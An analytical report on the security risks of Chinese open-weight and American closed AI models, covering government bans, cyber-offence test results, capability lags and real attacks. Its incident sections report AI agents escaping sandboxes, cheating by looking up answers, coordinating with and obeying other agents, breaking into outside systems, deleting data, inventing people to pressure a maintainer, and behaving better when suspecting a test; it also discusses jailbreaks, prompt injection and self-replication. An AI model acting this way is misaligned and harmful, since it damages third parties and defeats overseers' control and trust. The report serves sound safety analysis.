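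According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department's main reasons for its 2026 order were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese authorities have extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that officials' prompts could give Beijing useful intelligence. Its sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's report and a security company's analysis of the iPhone app. On the models themselves, DHS gave a warning rather than a test result, writing only that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

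The order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models. Some of these could run entirely on American servers and send nothing to China, so the argument about Chinese servers does not apply to them, and the only remaining reason to ban them is the warning about malware. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors too. Other private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

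Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If the 60 days ran from the order's date of 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice, but the notice does not specify how to count them. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security.

Data handling is a good reason for a government to ban its officials from using a foreign AI service. A government doesn't need to test a model to decide that its officials should not send their prompts to a rival state. But a ban made for that reason isn't evidence that the model is dangerous to run elsewhere, so the number of bans doesn't prove that DeepSeek's weights are unsafe.

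### What self-hosting fixes

Even Hartford concedes that sending prompts to DeepSeek's service raises a real data sovereignty problem. Self-hosting the model solves it because DeepSeek never receives the prompts, so Chinese authorities can't demand them from the company and an unsecured DeepSeek database can't expose them.

The model itself still has weaknesses. Christakis cites a benchmark by the Finnish security company WithSecure that tested models against attacks using instructions hidden in their input. The attacks succeeded 77% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 ranked 17th of the 19 models tested.

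Downloading a model also introduces a risk that users of the app don't have. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights, but it found altered copies, uploaded by other people, that could run arbitrary code when loaded. HiddenLayer, another security company, warned that the official model's configuration required users to let Python code supplied with the model run on their machines. That code was not necessarily malicious, but an organisation should read it before running it, and should download the weights only from DeepSeek's official page.

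The organisation also becomes responsible for its own records. If a hospital stores its doctors' prompts in a database that is open to the internet, any patient information in them is as exposed as the chats Wiz found.

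## Do powerful open-weight models from abroad help attackers?

Attackers can use a downloaded model more freely than a closed service, but the model must also be good enough at hacking to be useful to them. In July 2026, it was doubtful whether the best Chinese open-weight models were good enough. American and British testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 exploit-building tasks, and it did not take full control of its target in any of them. By December, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was breaking into simulated company networks about as often as Claude Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. There is much less evidence of what criminals have done with such models.

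### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The company behind a closed model can monitor its users, fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Users can also modify the model so that it stops refusing requests.

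Suppose Moonshot learned that a gang was using K3.1 Pro to break into clinics. The company could close the gang's accounts on its own service and train the next version to refuse such work, but it could not change or disable a copy running on the gang's own server.

Some criminals get access to closed models by stealing login details or buying access from resellers. But the provider can cut off that access once it notices, and the criminal then has to find another account.

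The size of the strongest open-weight models makes them somewhat harder to misuse. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most criminals would need to rent servers or use a third-party host, which can close their accounts. Smaller models need less hardware, but even the Flash version of GLM-5.3 is far too large for an ordinary laptop. It has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

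The danger comes from the open weights, not the developer's nationality. But the most capable open-weight models come from China, and neither the US nor the UK government can order the Chinese developer Moonshot to withhold its weights.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were suited to people with a technical background and little security experience, and the eight hardest required experts with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released about four months earlier. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, so the result probably doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tasks.

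Breaking into a company takes many such tasks in a row. Testers measure this on a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must find its own way from one machine to the next. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

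GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were also cheap to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with it. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into could use a weak, cheap model against many targets until one attack succeeds.

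Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. They tested K3's ability to build exploits on all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. A model can earn credit for up to 16 achievements per task, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

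Partial credit makes K3 look closer to the best models than it was. An exploit that only crashes a browser is a nuisance, but arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, lets an attacker run any program on the target, which can lead to theft or ransom. K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed notes that later steps are harder because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 had therefore covered less than half of the difficulty when it passed the halfway step. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and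 gave it initial access to the network.

K3 did better in other tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, ran its own copy and found that K3 performed strongly on bounded tasks, including browser exploitation and forging certificates. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. These findings don't contradict the result of zero out of 41, because Chrome's engine is unusually hardened and many real targets are less well protected.

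The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done so much worse at building exploits than at ordinary coding because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This theory fits K3's results, but it gives little reason to expect the weakness to last, because a developer can also train hacking ability directly.

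### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Such a weakness can shrink quickly, as it did with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for the model, still well behind Mythos 5 (78.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%), but it was slightly ahead of both on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 in September to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

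Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further rather than building a new model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend its ExploitBench score to more than double. If training a model to code and find bugs also makes it better at attacks, developers can't easily offer the first two skills without the third.

Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out which flaw it repairs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model reliably built working attacks, and that about $1,000 of computing was enough for one. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords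 from someone who merely opened a malicious web page.

The researchers attacked no real users in this experiment. It is still closer to ordinary crime than most benchmarks are, because the target was a current browser and the starting material was public. The gap of days or weeks between a fix and an update is an old weakness. It was tolerable when few people could quickly turn a fix into an attack, but it becomes much more dangerous when a downloadable model can do so.

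Evaluators need to check high scores on such tests for cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also found it breaking instructions in separate evaluations. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Scores inflated by cheating overstate the skill being tested, but a model that can escape a sandbox may still be dangerous.

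### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task.

The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

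| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model ended up slightly below DeepSeek's, which fits Moonshot's stated aim but shows how modest that aim was. Removing data does have the advantage of being harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. Stripping out refusals doesn't restore knowledge that the model never learned, so a user would have to train it in, which takes data, skill and computing power.

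UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports Kimi's results on three new ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Both models used the same agent set-up and standard hacking tools, with no internet access. The testers disabled Mythos 5's safeguards. They used Kimi as Moonshot served it, and it refused none of the tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the ranges:

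| Range | Defences and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and reduced privileges; the model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No planted attack path and no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

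Kimi succeeded three times and Mythos 5 twice, which is too small a difference to show that Kimi is the better attacker. With only ten attempts, a true success rate from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that the two were close, since Kimi reached step 20 of 23 on Doing Life and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

Successful Kimi runs cost about $42 each, but an attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, a break-in would cost around $140 on Doing Life and around $420 on the advanced range. Both are much less than a skilled hacker's wages for several days, and the attacker needs much less skill.

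The failures on Zero Energy are reassuring only up to a point, because a model that could complete the attack one time in ten would still fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time. More worryingly, OpenAI's two GPT-6 Astra models, both closed, solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If that is right, a downloadable model could soon attack networks that have no obvious weakness.

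### What the ranges leave out

The networks in these tests have no security team or automated system that responds to an intrusion, so a model loses nothing by setting off alerts. In a bank, an agent that tried one noisy technique after another might lose its access within minutes. Both Doing Life ranges also contain an attack path that their builders planted, whereas an attacker on a real network doesn't know whether a path exists. The networks are entirely on company premises, so the results are weak evidence about companies that keep their systems in the cloud.

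These omissions make the models look more dangerous to well-defended organisations than they are. They matter less for a dental practice or a small town council, where nobody monitors the network overnight. For such organisations, the test may be fairly realistic, except for the planted path.

Some test conditions also held the models back. On the new ranges, they had no internet access, so they couldn't look up recently published flaws, and no human helped when they got stuck. A moderately skilled criminal could give a model both internet access and help. UK AISI also said that it had not tuned its set-up to the open-weight models in its July tests and had probably underestimated them slightly.

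### How CAISI measures the lag

Governments often express the danger as a capability lag, which is how many months one group of models trails the best models of another. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method, item response theory, comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Software then finds the ability score for each model and the difficulty score for each task that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. The scores are on a common scale, so a model's chance on a task depends only on the difference between the two:

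odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, and on a harder task that V4 solves only one time in ten, it would succeed about 61% of the time.

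CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by plotting the best American models' scores by release date and finding when they reached V4's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject. V4 fits that assumption poorly because its gap with GPT-5.5 varied widely by subject. Both models scored 96% on one of three mathematics benchmarks, and V4 came close to GPT-5.5 in the sciences. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, V4 solved 32% of the tasks, a figure CAISI estimated from a sample, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The eight-month figure averages over these differences, so judging the hacking risk requires the separate cyber figure.

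### Eight months, two months or four?

DeepSeek's own benchmarks made V4 look about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. Hartford objected to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek because outsiders cannot check private tests, and that objection applies to a small part of the V4 estimate. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4 were private. One belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent non-profit, and the other, PortBench, is CAISI's own. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, so PortBench would have counted for 10% of the total if the estimate had used only those nine benchmarks.

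V4 also fell well behind on the hacking benchmark, which is public. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. That makes CAISI's figure more credible than DeepSeek's, though weighting the subjects differently would have changed the number of months.

UK AISI's July estimate was shorter, at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It covers only hacking and compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The different comparison matters little in practice, because the open-weight models UK AISI tested in July were Chinese. It put V4 Pro five months behind on short tasks and more than seven behind on the range, close to CAISI's eight. GLM-5.2, a newer model, brought the lower end of the estimate down to four months.

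Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in general ability since January. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of cyber tests.

| Estimate | Model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
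| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | About 4½ months |

The best-supported estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and the eight-month figure is out of date for the strongest open-weight models. The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in the closed models of spring 2026, and open-weight models reached comparable ability after roughly the usual delay.

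The lag is also a poor measure of how long attackers wait for a capable model. UK AISI counts from the release of a closed model, but Anthropic never let the general public use Mythos 5. For a criminal who could not access Mythos 5, K3.1 Pro may have been the first chance to use a model that good.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The best open-weight models therefore have nearly as much general scientific knowledge as the best American models. They also refuse less readily, and users can remove their refusals.

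Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as the knowledge tested by a science exam. CAISI didn't check whether the models' answers to sensitive biology questions were right. UK AISI warns that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other abilities. To find out how much these models would help someone make a pathogen, a tester could give novices harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, then compare those who had the model with those who had only a search engine.

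### Evidence from real attacks

Criminals and state hackers already use AI. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that in May 2026 Google described criminals who were preparing a mass attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI help. In November CrowdStrike reported that VAPOR PANDA, a hacking group with links to China, had used AI agents to target more than 200 organisations. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* cites this report and one from Google about attackers who used teams of AI agents and stolen credentials for language models.

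These cases are weak evidence about Chinese open-weight models. An attacker who steals credentials is using someone else's account on a hosted service, which he wouldn't need if he ran an open-weight model on his own server. A group with state backing may also have access to good models and skilled people regardless of what Moonshot publishes.

The NCSC has provided the clearest evidence linking attacks to open-weight models. On 24 November it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

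Open-weight models help real attackers, but how much harm they add is unknown. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests that open models contributed to it, but timing alone can't separate their effect from that of resold access. Without open models, some attackers would have bought more resold access and others would have given up.

Documented cases probably understate misuse of open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own usage records for hacking and publish what they find, but nobody holds such records for a model run on a private server. Investigators would have to recover the attacker's machine or recognise the model from traces it left on the victim's network. Firms that investigate break-ins could help fill this gap by publishing how often they identify a model, and which one.

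### Defenders use open models too

Open-weight models from abroad can also help defenders. During a security test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents, which ran on closed models, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the largest site for sharing models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

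Defenders have practical reasons to want such models. A hospital investigating a break-in can use one to study its records on its own machines, without sending patients' data to anyone. Closed models may refuse to build the exploit that a security team needs to test a repair. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable hacking models only to organisations that register, and since June a US government order has barred foreign nationals from using Mythos. A security team in Brazil may therefore have no better option than Kimi or GLM.

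Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, replied that this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He pointed out that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point. Mozilla had already found and repaired the flaws, and users were vulnerable only because they hadn't received the repairs. A faster update would have helped them, but better AI for finding flaws would not have. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations that can act on what a model finds, such as large software companies and cloud providers, whose repairs protect millions of customers at once.

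Defenders can also benefit before the weights are public. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 applied the same idea on a much smaller scale. A head start of several months would let the makers of widely used software fix many more vulnerabilities, and the hospital and the team in Brazil would still get the open weights afterwards. The delay would not help organisations that don't install the fixes.

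## Do American models carry the same risks?

American models carry most of the same risks as Chinese ones. Several have also broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, which no Chinese model is known to have done. Customers abroad also risk losing access to American models by US government order, a risk that Washington's warnings about Chinese AI leave out. In June 2026, such an order took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days.

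### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work as separate agents without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck left messages for each other on a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

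They ran code on dozens of servers at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The break-in didn't help the agents with their tasks. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version didn't.

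OpenAI was slow to recognize what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Some agents refused to take part. Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. CAISI's hijacking tests are designed to detect much the same weakness.

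### Claude Mythos 5 and the British test

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

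Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

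UK AISI had a similar experience with Mythos 5 that July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the model had not escaped from anything.

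*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether this was an isolated event. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
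| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Better training may explain part of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own re-creation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tools' responses were fabricated.

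Testers need to observe what a model does, not only ask what it intends. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the British incident with added notes that said the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked anyway. Even with an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

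### Kimi K3's exit from its sandbox

In August, Frontier Security, an American startup, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox during a test of its defensive security skills. The model found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for the answers, but did not attack anyone.

Frontier built its test with Inspect, a free tool that UK AISI publishes. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the sandbox as the British government's, which wrongly made the episode sound like a breach of a state laboratory. Ticong (2026) explains in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the network settings allowed some outside connections, including to GitHub. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access. UK AISI called the company's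 claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the tool themselves.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that Kimi lacks the internal guardrails of other models, but the incident is weak evidence for that. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The models it names are American.

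Singer's point about which version of the model was involved is stronger. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models or deliberately lowered safeguards, whereas the Kimi K3 that Frontier tested was available to anyone.

| Tester | Models | How they got online | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
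| OpenAI | Unreleased research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke through the barriers | Intrusion at Hugging Face, limited private data taken |
| Anthropic | Four Claude models | Configuration mistake | Break-ins at several organisations, user data taken, records deleted |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Testers allowed it | None found |
| Frontier Security | Kimi K3 | Settings left a path open | None |

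This table does not establish that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones. American developers had the strongest hacking models that summer, tested them hard with their protections lowered, searched their records, and published what they found. Anthropic's search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. A developer that searched less carefully or did not publish its findings would have fewer known incidents. MiniMax's admission that its M4 model escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure suggests that Chinese developers face the same problem.

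The incidents do undermine the idea that a model is safe because a well-resourced American company tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents got online in different ways, but that in all the cases "they weren't being monitored".

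Ordinary customers of closed American models have more protection than these testers had. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same tests more than a hundredfold. The weights of a downloaded model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro don't include comparable safeguards.

### Jailbreaks and a cancelled release

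American models resisted CAISI's common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's did, but the protection varies by company. FAR.AI, whose researchers broke DeepSeek V4's safeguards, also found many jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, made by the American developer xAI, and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model has strong safeguards because its developer is American. But these findings don't show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are as weak as V4, because a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

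In June, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the guardrails of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, a related model that the company offered to the public. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the simple attacks that beat GLM-5.3 never worked on its safeguarded Claude models, because a model that stops simple attacks may still fail against skilled, persistent attackers.

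Developers can also act on what their tests find. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. After the Hugging Face incident, it also paused some training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, so they are better evidence of serious testing than a published framework is. MiniMax made a comparable decision when it removed capabilities from the public version of M4.

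However, OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra alone, so it could have decided the other way. Foreign governments whose citizens use its products had no say.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

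The order came about a day after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding. The programmer Willison got the impression that officials had missed an important difference between the two models, since Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

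The order's legal basis is also doubtful. The government relied on export-control law, but when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the United States. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how its models would be used. Some people would call the June order retaliation. Whatever the motive, Rasser objects that the government had no trusted, standard procedure for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate response.

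The motive hardly matters to a foreign customer. A hospital in Brazil that had built its records system around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model over a weekend because of a dispute it had no part in. Nine months earlier, Lutnick had called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and his letter gave Anthropic's customers abroad good reason to think the same about relying on American AI.

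Organisations outside the United States had similar worries before the order. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. Later that year the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

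The equivalent in AI is to self-host an open-weight model, because neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch off a copy that already runs on the customer's own machines. The model doesn't have to be Chinese, since the American models gpt-oss and Gemma are also free to download. But self-hosting doesn't guarantee access to the next version, which the developer can keep closed. The Chinese government, too, was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models that July.

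American developers have agreements with CAISI to test their closed models, but foreign governments also depend on these companies' cooperation for such tests. The headline of eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* indicates that even UK AISI, which had worked closely with Anthropic, can be left out.

### American models seen from China

Chinese officials objected to ChatGPT in 2023 for much the same reason that American officials later objected to DeepSeek. That April, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body under the central bank, warned that such tools could leak data across borders and told payments industry staff not to enter confidential information about the country or the financial sector. The US Department of Homeland Security gave nearly the same reason when it ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in 2026.

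American developers have also cut off Chinese companies. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its paid service in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A Chinese bank would therefore be unwise to rely on either developer, however secure its models are.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, which tested whether an American and a Chinese model could each set up a working copy of itself on a computer when told to. Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's Qwen in nine. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. Both models are now old, but Pan and colleagues treated this danger as a problem with advanced AI in general, not with one country's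 products.

### Origin, openness and capability

A model's country of origin determines which government can demand the data sent to its developer, influence the model's answers, and order the developer to stop serving foreigners. American models carry these risks too, though independent courts and the absence of compulsory political tests generally make them smaller. The International Criminal Court may reasonably consider American models the greater risk.

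Releasing a model for download reverses some of these dangers. Once the model is published, nobody can withdraw it from a hospital or a criminal. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline within days of hearing about a jailbreak, but no government could have done that with downloaded copies of DeepSeek V4.

Capability determines how much damage a model can do, whether a criminal directs it or it exceeds its instructions, but not how often the model misbehaves. UK AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking also depends mostly on the developer's work.

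The evidence is weakest on whether Chinese agents exceed their instructions more often than American ones. All eight models in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues were American. UK AISI could run the same 100 scenarios on Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 and compare the results with those for Mythos 5, though it would have to check how often each model treated a scenario as a possible test.

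## Which testing standards do governments apply or propose for foreign models?

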